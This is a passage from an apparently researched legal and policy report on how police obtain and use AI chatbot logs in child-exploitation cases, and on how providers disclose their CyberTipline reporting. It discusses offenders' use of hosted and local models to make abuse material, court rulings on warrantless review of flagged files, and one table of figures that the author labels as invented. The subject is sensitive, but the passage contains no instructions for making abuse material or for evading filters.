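What users write in prompts may also be untrue. A jury convicted Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, of conspiracy to kidnap after he discussed kidnapping and eating women in online chats. The trial judge acquitted him, and in 2015 the Second Circuit upheld the acquittal, finding the chats as consistent with fantasy as with a real plan. Similarly, a user who writes a sexual roleplay about a niece may not have one. The argument is much weaker when someone asks for an illegal image, because they want the image even if it is for a fantasy.

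Some users will say they were testing the filter. A genuine tester often leaves other evidence, such as notes, an employer's instructions or a message telling the provider about the flaw. Police should look for this evidence before they charge anyone, although a good motive may not be a legal defence.

### How police obtain a log

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what online services may reveal about their customers and sets out how the government can demand it. It generally forbids a provider to volunteer the contents of communications, with an exception for CyberTipline reports. Police have several ways to get records:

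| Step | What police get | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline report | Whatever the provider included | Nothing from police |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet; the provider keeps a copy for 90 days, renewable | A letter or online request |
| Subpoena | Name, address, payment details, session times and IP addresses | Usually a prosecutor or grand jury, without a judge |
| Court order | Other account records, but in practice not the conversation | A judge, and specific facts that make the records relevant |
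| Warrant | Prompts, responses and uploaded files | A judge, and probable cause |
| Emergency disclosure | Whatever the provider chooses to give | The provider's good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury |

A preservation request comes first because it doesn't need a judge's approval and stops scheduled deletion. A provider that files a report must already preserve the report's contents for a year, so the request is most useful for accounts the report doesn't cover, or for companies that haven't filed one.

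After an initial report, OpenAI sends supplemental reports about the worst cases, including ongoing abuse. According to the U.S. Code, Congress amended section 2258A in December 2025 so that NCMEC makes this supplemental data available to police with the report.

Emergency disclosure is appropriate when a conversation suggests that someone is currently abusing a child. The statute allows the provider to go straight to the local police but does not require it to.

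Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers chatbots, although Congress wrote it long before they existed. For two decades, courts have treated what people type into websites as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it, and they have counted search queries as the contents of communications. She concludes that police need a warrant for both prompts and responses. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant for user content, while xAI's is vaguer, referring to "a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The Act's definitions also determine who is a "provider" under section 2258A, so a company that insists on a warrant would struggle to argue that it has no duty to report.

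### Investigations that used chatbot records

The best-known case began outside the AI company. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, reported in Forbes on a newly unsealed order from a federal court in Maine. The federal agency Homeland Security Investigations had been trying since 2019 to identify a suspected operator or moderator of at least 15 dark web forums, according to Heise's *Precedent*. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and its answers. These exchanges appeared unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

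The agents asked OpenAI for the account behind those exchanges, along with its other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet (Pfefferkorn, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, 2025). But the agents identified their suspect from personal details he had given them in the chats, according to Red Hot Cyber's *What you write on ChatGPT is evidence* (2025). OpenAI's records therefore at most corroborated an identification that the agents could make without them. Prosecutors had charged the suspect by October 2025, and he had not yet entered a plea.

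Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow because only one account could have produced those exchanges. She worries about broader "reverse prompt warrants" that ask for everyone who typed a certain thing. An investigator might well want a list of everyone who asked for a certain kind of abuse image, but that list would include researchers and people whose requests a classifier had misread. OpenAI requires each demand to identify the account unambiguously, which should exclude reverse warrants if the company enforces the rule.

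In two 2026 cases involving Grok, reports led police to a phone. In one, in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, xAI reported 37 image files that a user had uploaded or shared through Grok over ten days in April. Detectives connected the account's email and IP addresses to a man's home and devices, according to Hoodline's *Grok Chatbot Trail Leads Cops to Bucks County Man* (2026), a local news report. They obtained a search warrant and found the Grok account active on his phone, along with computer-generated sexual images of what appeared to be minors. A judge set bail at $200,000, and no verdict had been reported by June. Many of xAI's 2025 reports lacked the user details that made this search possible.

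The Arkansas case moved even faster. On 8 June, police in Bentonville received a tip about a photographer's use of Grok, and they searched his home two days later, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas*. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619*, police allege that he used photographs of a ten-year-old client and other children as reference images, which would link the generated images to real children. They also say they found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone. He faces more than 200 charges and pleaded not guilty in July.

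A tip can also lead investigators to suspected crimes it did not mention. In June 2026 prosecutors in Minnesota charged a man after a report from Google. MinneapoliMedia's *Columbia Heights Man Charged After BCA Investigation* (2026) reports that, according to investigators, he admitted making explicit images of children with AI. Investigators also accuse him of recording sexual conduct involving a child. The case had only just reached court.

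The clearest example of investigators using the prompts themselves involves an adult victim. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI used a warrant to obtain the Grok prompts with which a man allegedly made more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. Agents already had a suspect, so they could request the prompts from one named account.

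### Opening a reported file without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not a company's searches of its customers' files. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a package, and federal agents looked inside again without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because there was "a virtual certainty" that the package held nothing else of significance. This private search doctrine lets an officer look again at what a private person has already seen, but not search further.

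The doctrine is simple to apply if a provider's employee has read the prompts and viewed the photograph before reporting them. It is much harder if only software has examined them. Three appeals court decisions set out the problem:

- In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the email unopened. An NCMEC analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent and that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search.
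- In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a detective opened two files that Google's software had matched. The Sixth Circuit held that he needed no warrant, because hash matching is so accurate that he could learn nothing new.
- In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an agent opened four files that Google had matched. The Ninth Circuit held that he did need a warrant. Google's report gave only a general label, so he learned more by looking, and the Google employee who had once viewed the same images had seen somebody else's copies.

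Other courts have since ruled both ways. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with *Miller* in July 2026, in an opinion quoted in *CA11*, a post on a blog about search law. It reasoned that the computer had only spared a second person from having to confirm what the first had already concluded. The table shows how each court ruled on hash-matched files that no employee had viewed.

| Federal appeals court | Did police need a warrant? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
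|---|---|---|
| Fifth, *Reddick* (2018) | No | Yes |
| Sixth, *Miller* (2020) | No | Yes |
| Ninth, *Wilson* (2021) | Yes | No |
| Second, *Maher* (2024) | Yes | Yes, because police acted in good faith |
| Fourth, *Lowers* (2026) | Yes | Yes, because later steps had weakened the link to the search |
| Eleventh, *Brillhart* (2026) | No | Yes |
| D.C., *Johnson* (2026) | Undecided | Yes, because a magistrate judge had said no warrant was needed |
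| Seventh, *Braun* (2026) | Undecided; the government did not dispute it | Yes, because other facts justified the search |

State and federal rulings also conflict. In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that police could view a hash-matched Snapchat file without a warrant, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). In *Braun*, a federal judge in the same state held that a Wisconsin agent needed a warrant. Michael Gasper, the defendant in the Snapchat case, has asked the US Supreme Court to review the state ruling, and the justices scheduled his petition for their 28 September conference, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

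The right-hand column suggests that defendants seldom escape conviction this way. But courts excused several of these searches because the law was unclear at the time. An officer in New York or California who opens an unviewed file today can't easily claim that the law is unclear.

Courts disagree about whether users lose their expectation of privacy when a provider's terms of service reserve a right to scan and disclose what they store. The Fourth Circuit held in *Lowers* that such terms may reduce that expectation but do not eliminate it against the police, according to *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The Seventh Circuit took the opposite view in May 2026 in a case about Dropbox files. In October, the defendant, Adam Blocker, asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*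 (2026) relies on the Court's June ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they obtained a phone user's location data from Google.

Chatbots would be a harder test of the argument than cloud storage. A prompt is a message to the provider's own system, and the Supreme Court has long held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect someone who confides in a person who then tells the police. But people now tell chatbots things they would once have kept in a diary, and *Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that they give up that privacy through ordinary use of a technology.

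### Why it matters whether an employee looked

AI services will often be in a weaker position than Google was in *Miller*, because the Sixth Circuit's reasoning depends on a person having once viewed an identical file. When a classifier flags a new image or a typed request, no one has done so. Even for slightly altered copies of known videos, the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) found no court that had applied the private search doctrine, and declined to apply it itself.

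A provider has reason to have an employee read a flagged prompt before reporting it, because police and NCMEC's staff can then read the same text without a warrant. A Stanford study of the CyberTipline found that NCMEC and police often could not open files that a platform had not marked as viewed, which caused delays when a child might be in danger.

The reviewer should also record exactly which messages and files they opened. Wallentine's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* reports that Google's software flagged 156 files in *Lowers*, and the Fourth Circuit Blog (2026) reports that a Google employee had viewed only 31 of them. The police searched unlawfully when they opened others. For the Ohio man, a note that the reviewer "read the exchange and viewed the photograph" would cover the three prompts and the picture, but not twenty earlier conversations attached to the report unread.

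If nobody has looked at the reported material, police can still apply for a warrant, and the report's details help them get it. In *Braun* the government conceded that a CyberTip alone does not establish probable cause to search the location linked to an IP address. The Seventh Circuit upheld the warrant because the affidavit also described the companies' past reliability, a telling file name and a 2015 report that Braun's son had seen him chatting online with very young girls, according to Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026). A refused prompt has no file name and matches no list of known material, so a warrant application would have to rely mostly on the prompt's text.

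### Why a duty to scan could put evidence at risk

All of these cases depend on the provider having chosen to scan. If a law required the scan, a court could treat the provider as a government agent. The scan would then be a government search, done without a warrant or any reason to suspect most of the people searched. A defendant could ask the court to exclude the flagged prompt and any evidence police found because of it.

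A private company's search may count as a government search even without a formal order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated some drug tests by private railways as government searches, even though federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results.

The Court upheld the railways' drug and alcohol tests as a reasonable safety measure, so a scanning law would not necessarily fail. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant women for cocaine and gave the results to police, because the immediate purpose was to collect evidence for law enforcement. A law that required AI companies to scan prompts and report users looks much more like the hospital's programme than the railways' tests.

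Congress has tried to avoid turning providers' searches into government searches by requiring providers to report the violations they find but not to look for them. The statute's disclaimer once said that providers need not "seek" evidence of violations, and in 2018 Congress replaced that word with "search, screen, or scan for". The D.C. Circuit cited the clause in *Johnson* when it described Google's scanning as voluntary. The Seventh Circuit was sceptical of Blocker's argument that cooperating with NCMEC made Dropbox's search a government one, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026).

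The distinction weakens if a law punishes companies for not knowing. Park (2025) makes this objection to the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would require providers to report drug crimes and forbid deliberate blindness to them. In this view, companies would start large automated searches to protect themselves, and defendants could argue that the government caused the searches.

Lawmakers who want AI services to do more can avoid most of this risk by regulating the product. A rule that an image generator must not produce CSAM lets the company decide how to comply and does not require it to gather evidence against anyone. Providers can help by recording their own reasons for filtering prompts, such as protecting their users and enforcing their rules.

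### Proving that a log is genuine and complete

Before a jury sees a log, the prosecution must offer enough evidence that the log is what they say it is. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party do this with a qualified person's written certificate for computer-generated records, and for copies whose hash matches the original. An AI company's engineer therefore usually doesn't need to testify at trial that the system recorded certain words from a certain account.

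A provider's certificate for its prompt logs does not prove who wrote the prompts. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a child-exploitation case involving Facebook chats, the Third Circuit refused to treat Facebook's certificate as proof of authorship. It accepted the chats because other evidence, including the victims' testimony, linked the chats to the defendant.

A provider's commentary on a log can be harder to use as evidence than the log itself. In *United States v. Cameron* (2012), the First Circuit held that Yahoo's reports to NCMEC amounted to testimony, so prosecutors could not use them without letting the defence question someone responsible for them. The court treated routine login records as ordinary business records. A provider should therefore keep the raw log separate from the reviewer's description of it, so that the log can go to the jury even if the reviewer is unavailable.

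Logs can also be incomplete. In 2026 OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described a plan to kill his former girlfriend, and an officer who read two months of records found his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The man pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. Replies may matter more in a child-exploitation case, because if a roleplay character turns out to be fourteen, they could show whether the user or the model chose that age.

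Software can also add words the user never typed. An app may put its own instructions in front of each request, and some image generators rewrite a short prompt into a longer one before making the picture. A log should record who or what wrote each part of the prompt.

Deliberate alteration of logs is less likely, but a company may have a stake in what they show. xAI is suing the Arkansas photographer while families there sue xAI, according to OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026). Nothing suggests that xAI has changed any record. A provider in this position can protect itself by hashing the log when it first preserves it and recording everyone who opens it afterwards.

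### What the defence can see

Prosecutors must let the defence inspect the records they plan to use and must disclose evidence that favours the accused. If a log contains CSAM, federal law requires the images to stay in the custody of the government or the court, where the defence has to examine them.

The defence has more trouble getting records that police never requested. A defendant may want the months of ordinary conversations that show he was writing a novel. The Stored Communications Act gives police a way to compel the contents of an account but provides none for defendants, and providers commonly cite it when they refuse defence subpoenas. A provider may release a user's own conversations with the user's consent, and many services let users download them. But banning an account may cut off that access just when the user needs it. A provider should let banned users request a copy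 of the text, without any illegal images, for as long as it preserves the records.

### Whether chatbot conversations are privileged

No general privilege protects what people tell a chatbot. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer, and the federal psychotherapist privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), covers those with licensed therapists. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed. The judge suggested that the exchanges might have been privileged if a lawyer had directed the defendant to use Claude. The Fifth Amendment doesn't protect prompts either, because nobody compelled the user to type them.

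Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" like those that cover conversations with doctors and lawyers. It would help survivors and others who might not seek help if they feared exposure. It need not protect the Ohio man, because it could have the same exception as attorney-client privilege, which does not cover clients who use a lawyer's services to commit a crime. Until a legislature creates such a privilege, a provider that offers confidential help should tell users that a court can still order the provider to hand over their conversations.

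## Judging what providers disclose about their reporting

Court cases show how police used a handful of logs. Most of what the public can learn about how often AI companies report their users, and how often those reports are wrong, comes from figures the companies choose to publish. Several large providers now publish a count of their CyberTipline reports, but none of the ten compared below appears to say how many of its reports concern a typed request with no file attached.

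### What ten providers publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026. OpenAI says it reports both uploads and requests, so the totals combine the two. It could probably separate them, since *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's progress report on AI companies' child-safety commitments, mentions an OpenAI tool that picks out text-based crimes for human review and reporting.

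Anthropic (2026) comes closest to a breakdown. It divides its 15,079 reports by how it found the material: 12,614 came from hash matches, 2,018 came from a classifier for new images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child at imminent risk. Anthropic does not explain the other 254 reports. A refused request for an abuse image fits none of the three categories.

In August, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) gave Google's latest figure, 53,000 reports in 30 days. About 11% of those reports included a file that Google's software had tagged as likely AI-generated. The software tags such files wherever Google finds them and whatever tool made them, so the 11% doesn't show how many were made with Gemini. Google counts text that solicits CSAM as a "piece of content", but it does not publish how many pieces were text.

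| Provider | Latest count | Period | Typed requests, uploads and outputs separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126,597 reports | January to June 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | 15,079 reports | January to June 2026 | No; separated by detection method |
| Google | 53,000 reports, all services | 30 days to August 2026 | No |
| xAI | Over 127,000 reports | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | No |
| Amazon | 26,500 confirmed reports, all services | 2025 | No; training data separate |
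| Meta | Over 2.6 million reports | October to December 2025 | No figure for Meta AI |
| Microsoft | No clear count for its AI products | | No |
| Stability AI | No clear public count | | No |
| Character.AI | At least 100 reports, according to NCMEC | 2025 | No |
| Midjourney | No clear public count | | No |

xAI gave its figures in Fernández's letter to Senator Grassley. Meta's count, from the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the companies' replies, is twenty times OpenAI's for half the time, but it comes from social networks and messaging apps with billions of users. Amazon's 26,500 is what remained of 1,120,171 reports after it retracted its mistaken matches in training data. Amazon also blocks abusive prompts in its AI products, but it doesn't publish how many.

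The last four companies in the table are harder to judge. Stability AI promised yearly transparency reports from 2025, and Microsoft publishes a regular report on digital safety, but neither gives a figure that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's. Midjourney and Character.AI, like xAI, were not among the eleven companies Portnoff and Simpson covered. NCMEC's annual list of reports by company is the best public source for companies that publish little themselves.

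A small company can disclose its reporting more clearly than a large one. Runway, which makes AI video tools, gives a total of 516 reports for 2025 in *Our Approach to Child Safety* and states that employees review everything its software flags and report all confirmed CSAM. Readers therefore know roughly what those reports contain, which they can't tell from OpenAI's figure of 126,597.

### NCMEC's breakdown of AI-linked reports

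NCMEC sees reports from every company, so it can attempt a breakdown that no provider offers. In NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published on 31 March, it said it had received more than 1.5 million AI-linked reports in 2025, of which Amazon's unusable ones made up 1.1 million. NCMEC now leaves Amazon's reports out of the headline and gives a total of more than 400,000:

| What the reports involved | Number in 2025 |
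|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | 200,000+ |

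The last row, "too little information", is the largest, and it has grown from 133,000 in March to 200,000. In March, the categories added up to about 70,000 less than the total. The increase closes most of that gap, so NCMEC seems to have moved the unexplained remainder into this group, although it has not said so.

No row counts text-only attempts. A user who typed a request, uploaded nothing and was refused might be counted among the 3,000 "other uses" or the 200,000 unexplained reports. The row of 145,000 is also ambiguous because NCMEC does not say whether "without text prompts included" means that the user typed nothing or that the company left the prompt out of its report.

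The second, third and fourth rows add up to the 182,000 reports that NCMEC describes as offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. Brooks describes them as "involving AI-generated content". Both descriptions go too far, since only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly involve AI-generated material. Four fifths of the 182,000 concern a user who used AI on an existing CSAM file, and in many cases that file may have been a photograph of real abuse.

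The revision also makes it hard to compare one year with the next. NCMEC still gives 67,000 AI-linked reports for 2024, and Amazon's AI account filed about 31,000 reports that year. If those 31,000 carried the AI label, the fair comparison is between about 36,000 reports in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, an eleven-fold rise. Using both totals from NCMEC's page gives a six-fold rise, and using the March headline gives a 22-fold rise.

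### Why a rising count may not mean more abuse

OpenAI's series has the steepest rise of any provider's:

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED article (Varner, 2025), shows that OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, while the pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold. A typical report covered several files in 2024 but only one in 2025, so more than two thirds of the apparent growth comes from spreading the same amount of material across more reports, not from more abuse on ChatGPT.

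ChatGPT also had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, according to Varner, so the 23-fold rise in reports was roughly six-fold per user. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to its larger capacity for reviewing reports and to new features that let people upload images. Both would raise the count even if users behaved as before, because a company with more reviewers can confirm more flags and a service that accepts images can receive illegal ones. Some of the six-fold rise may still reflect more offenders, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

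The ratio of one file per report is also odd because OpenAI advised other companies in April 2026 to file one report per user or incident. If it had followed that advice for long, its reports should contain several files on average, as Google's did when it reported 2.8 million pieces of content in about 600,000 reports. OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2026 should show whether it has changed how it reports. If it has, the number of reports could fall sharply while the amount of abuse stays the same.

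OpenAI counts a file again each time it reports that file. In the first half of 2026, its reports outnumbered the pieces of content by 371, so at least 371 reports contained no content. These could be text-only reports or supplements that add information to an earlier case. This gap is the only evidence of text-only attempts in OpenAI's figures, and it is too weak to use.

Detection methods change too. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it relied on hash matching, and 5,005 in the second half, when it also used classifiers. It then switched to counting reports instead of pieces of content, so the 15,079 for 2026 can't be compared directly with either earlier figure.

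Changing the threshold for reporting can raise or lower a provider's count. Amazon's count fell by more than 97% when people checked what its software had flagged. Roblox, a gaming platform, told Senator Grassley it would adjust its threshold to reduce reports that police can't use, so its total may drop next year. That drop alone wouldn't show that Roblox had become safer or less diligent.

Duplicates may distort xAI's figures most of all. The company filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, about 370 a day, and about 127,000 in the first 112 days of 2026, more than 1,100 a day. The increase followed the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, but it may not reflect a surge in abuse, because xAI had also resubmitted its earlier reports, on 28,255 users, by 10 January. Fernández does not say whether the 2026 total includes them. They could make up a large part of that total if xAI filed most of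 them again as new reports in January, but they add nothing if it updated the old ones.

### Civitai, Invoke and their flagged prompts

Comparisons between companies can mislead even when the figures come from the same document. Portnoff and Simpson asked companies how many prompts seeking child sexual exploitation material they had detected and how many reports they had sent to NCMEC. Civitai, a site where people share image models and generate pictures with them, detected 338,292 prompts and sent 191 reports. Invoke, an image-software company, detected 3,302 prompts and sent 3,302 reports.

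On these numbers, Invoke reported everyone who asked it for abuse material, while Civitai ignored more than 99.9% of the people who did the same on its service. A campaigner could publish that comparison with every figure correct.

The two companies counted different things. Civitai found 191 images generated by its service that a reviewer confirmed as CSAM, and it reported all of them. Invoke's 3,302 reports concerned prompts. At the time, Invoke had no software to detect abuse images among its outputs, so it could not have reported any that a filter missed. Civitai has the better record on generated images because it checked its outputs for abuse.

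The total also counts prompts rather than users, so one Civitai user who rewords a request thirty times can add thirty to it. Portnoff and Simpson define exploitation material much more broadly than CSAM, and include text that sexualises children. Civitai had trouble deciding where to draw the line for anime characters, and some of those prompts may have sought pictures that federal law does not require a provider to report. Civitai warned users about 1.7 million times and suspended those who persisted.

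Invoke's perfect ratio is less impressive than it looks. The company told Thorn that its filter errs towards false positives, so reporting every detected prompt may have sent innocent people's names to NCMEC. Invoke is also on NCMEC's list of companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked a usable location, so police could do little even with many of the accurate reports.

Civitai can still be criticized for not disclosing how many of the 338,292 prompts its filter flagged described a real child or explicitly asked for a realistic image. Some presumably did, and those deserved a report whether or not the system produced anything. The company says reviewers read every flagged prompt, and it could have given the number in one extra line of its disclosure.

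### Government requests for user data

OpenAI also publishes how often governments ask it for information. Its figures separate requests for account details ("non-content"), requests for prompts, responses and files ("content"), and emergency requests.

| Type of request | July to December 2025 | Led to disclosure | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
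| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI's disclosures in 2025 covered 307 accounts in response to non-content requests, 84 for content requests and one for an emergency request. The table leaves out US national-security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range, here 0 to 249.

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent NCMEC about 870 reports for every content request it received. A good report already contains the prompts and files, so police may not need to request them, and the ratio doesn't show that they ignore the reports. Most CyberTipline reports also concern people outside the United States, where police have found it slow to get content from American companies. If OpenAI's users follow the general pattern, about 9% of its reports, or 11,400, concerned Americans. Even counting only those, OpenAI sent nearly 80 reports for every content request, and the requests cover every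 kind of crime.

Police therefore seem to go back to OpenAI for an account's contents in only a small minority of cases. These figures don't show whether police close the rest or investigate them with what they have. OpenAI could help by stating how many requests concerned child exploitation and how many followed one of its own reports.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* asks every company to publish how much abuse material it acted on, how many accounts it acted against and how many reports it sent to outside authorities. It suggests that AI developers count training data and safety testing separately from what users do. They may also "consider" publishing how many prompts they rejected and which kinds were most common.

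The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary, and member companies fund the organisation. The organisation also lists OpenAI's page as an example of robust reporting, though that page has only two child-safety numbers and no count of rejected prompts.

A better disclosure would follow each kind of attempt from the first flag to the final decision. The figures in this table are invented, for a provider's six-month period:

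| Type of attempt | Flagged | Confirmed by a reviewer | Reported | Accounts reported | Reports withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of known CSAM | 8,000 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 3,100 | 12 |
| Upload of a new abuse image | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 900 | 25 |
| Photograph of a real child with a sexual instruction | 1,200 | 700 | 700 | 450 | 10 |
| Typed request, refused | 40,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 30 |
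| Abuse image that the system generated | 60 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 1 |

Under current practice, this provider would publish only its total of 11,740 reports. The table shows that typed requests were 77% of the flags but only 13% of the reports, and that the software was wrong about 34,000 of the 40,000 typed requests it flagged. Unlike the total, these figures would let child-protection groups ask what happened to the 4,500 confirmed requests that the company did not report, and let privacy groups ask why its staff had to read 34,000 innocent messages.

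The company should add the number of users or requests, so that readers can work out rates. It should also give the date of any change in features, thresholds or counting rules, and state what share of reports a person reviewed before filing. OpenAI told Thorn that any flag from its detection systems triggers human review, even a hash match. Google reviews newly found CSAM before acting on it. Neither company's count shows how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

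Providers should publish separate appeal figures for child-safety cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but these totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so a father whose medical photograph triggered a ban can't use them to estimate his chances. Google lets users appeal twice in child-safety cases, but its CSAM report doesn't include the number of accounts it restored.

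Providers should also disclose how long they keep reported material. Google keeps it for as long as the law requires or as long as it needs to improve its detection tools, whichever is longer. When it keeps material to improve those tools, it removes the link to the user's account. Without a maximum period, users cannot tell how long Google will hold the material. A company could publish how many reported files it still holds after the legally required period, and why.

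Outcomes are the hardest part, because providers often never hear what police did. Google publishes selected successes, including a report of a single known image that led to the rescue of three children. Brooks adds that automatic translation helped police in Thailand identify 47 victims from 43 reports in 2026. These cases are good evidence that reports can protect children, but it is hard to estimate from them how often this happens, because Google does not say how many translated reports produced no result. Police already give NCMEC feedback on some reports, and NCMEC could share the totals with each company without details of any investigation.

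### Why companies withhold details

The main reason companies give for withholding details is that offenders could exploit them. The Tech Coalition tells its members to calibrate what they publish to avoid this. This is a strong reason to withhold classifier thresholds, the exact number of warnings before a ban and the prompts that safety testers use. It is a much weaker reason to withhold last year's totals, because knowing that a company confirmed 6,000 typed requests does not help someone get the next one past its filter.

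Error rates fall somewhere between. Mistral, a French AI company, declined to give Thorn performance figures for its classifiers. A list of the kinds of image a classifier misses could help an offender, but OpenAI published such weaknesses for its free image classifier in November 2026 because buyers needed to know them. A company could publish how many of its flags reviewers rejected without describing what the software missed.

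Mistral said it could not yet count abusive prompts because it was still auditing its text. Small companies may have no staff for this work, and Thorn allowed for differences in resources and confidentiality when it collected the data. If a company has only a handful of reports, a detailed table might also make individual users easier to identify, so the company could publish ranges or combine several years.

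Companies have another reason for caution, which they mention less often: the public tends to treat a high count as a sign of a dangerous product. Pfefferkorn points out that the misunderstanding over Amazon's reports made its AI products look uniquely likely to generate CSAM, when the company had been checking its training data. A provider that searches more thoroughly and publishes more can easily look worse than one that does neither. This is a good reason to publish the breakdown along with the total, since journalists misread a bare total.

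No outsider routinely checks the figures. Thorn notes that it did not verify what the companies told it, and Amazon's mistaken figure of a million stood for months before anyone outside the company knew that most of the matches were false. Regulators can do more. Australian law, for example, lets the eSafety Commissioner order companies to answer set questions about abuse on their services. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* covers answers from Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp for the first half of 2025, but not from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Notices asking those three the same questions about typed requests, uploads and outputs would produce the first fairly comparable figures.

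## Local models and encrypted services

The figures in those disclosures cover only what companies saw. When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no company sees the request or the picture. Some newer hosted services come close to this by processing prompts in a form their own staff can't read.

### Why reporting duties stop at the user's computer

The reporting duty in section 2258A begins when a provider knows of an apparent crime, and local generation involves no provider. The developer published a file and does not know who uses it. The site that hosted the file may know which account or IP address downloaded it, but a download is not evidence of a crime, because nearly everyone who downloads a general-purpose model uses it lawfully. The clause that frees providers from monitoring makes no difference here, because the developer could not monitor these users anyway.

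With a local model, the only log is on the user's device. It can be detailed, because some image software stores information about the model and the request inside each picture. But police usually need a warrant to read it, so they first need a reason to suspect the person. If the man in Ohio had used a local model to sexualise his stepdaughter's photograph, no provider would have reported him. Police would have learned of it only if he shared the image, someone else found it, or they searched his computer for another reason.

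### How much abuse material comes from local models

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It calls open-source systems, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt, "the tool of choice" for offenders who make AI-generated CSAM. The foundation's analysts assess material found online and monitor dark web forums. In 2025 they confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before.

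These counts do not show how many of the files came from local models, because a picture often carries no reliable trace of the software that made it. The claim about open models is based on what offenders write and trade. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models, some of which offenders had trained on images of identified victims. Threads for sharing models had tens of thousands of views.

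People on such forums are unusually experienced and careful. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate is unlikely to post there, so forum posts overstate how much offenders in general rely on local models. On the other hand, the hotline can't see material that stays on a private device or passes through encrypted networks, and much of that material was probably made with local models.

NCMEC's figures have the opposite bias because they come from companies, and they include almost nothing about local generation. Hosted services can also produce harmful images very quickly if their safeguards are poor. Grok made an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, nearly three times the hotline's count for all of 2025, although many of those images would not have met the hotline's stricter criteria.

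Most likely, committed offenders who trade this material mainly use open models, while many other people try hosted services. Nobody knows what percentage either group makes up. Police could help by recording which tools they find on seized devices and publishing the totals.

### The Anderegg prosecution

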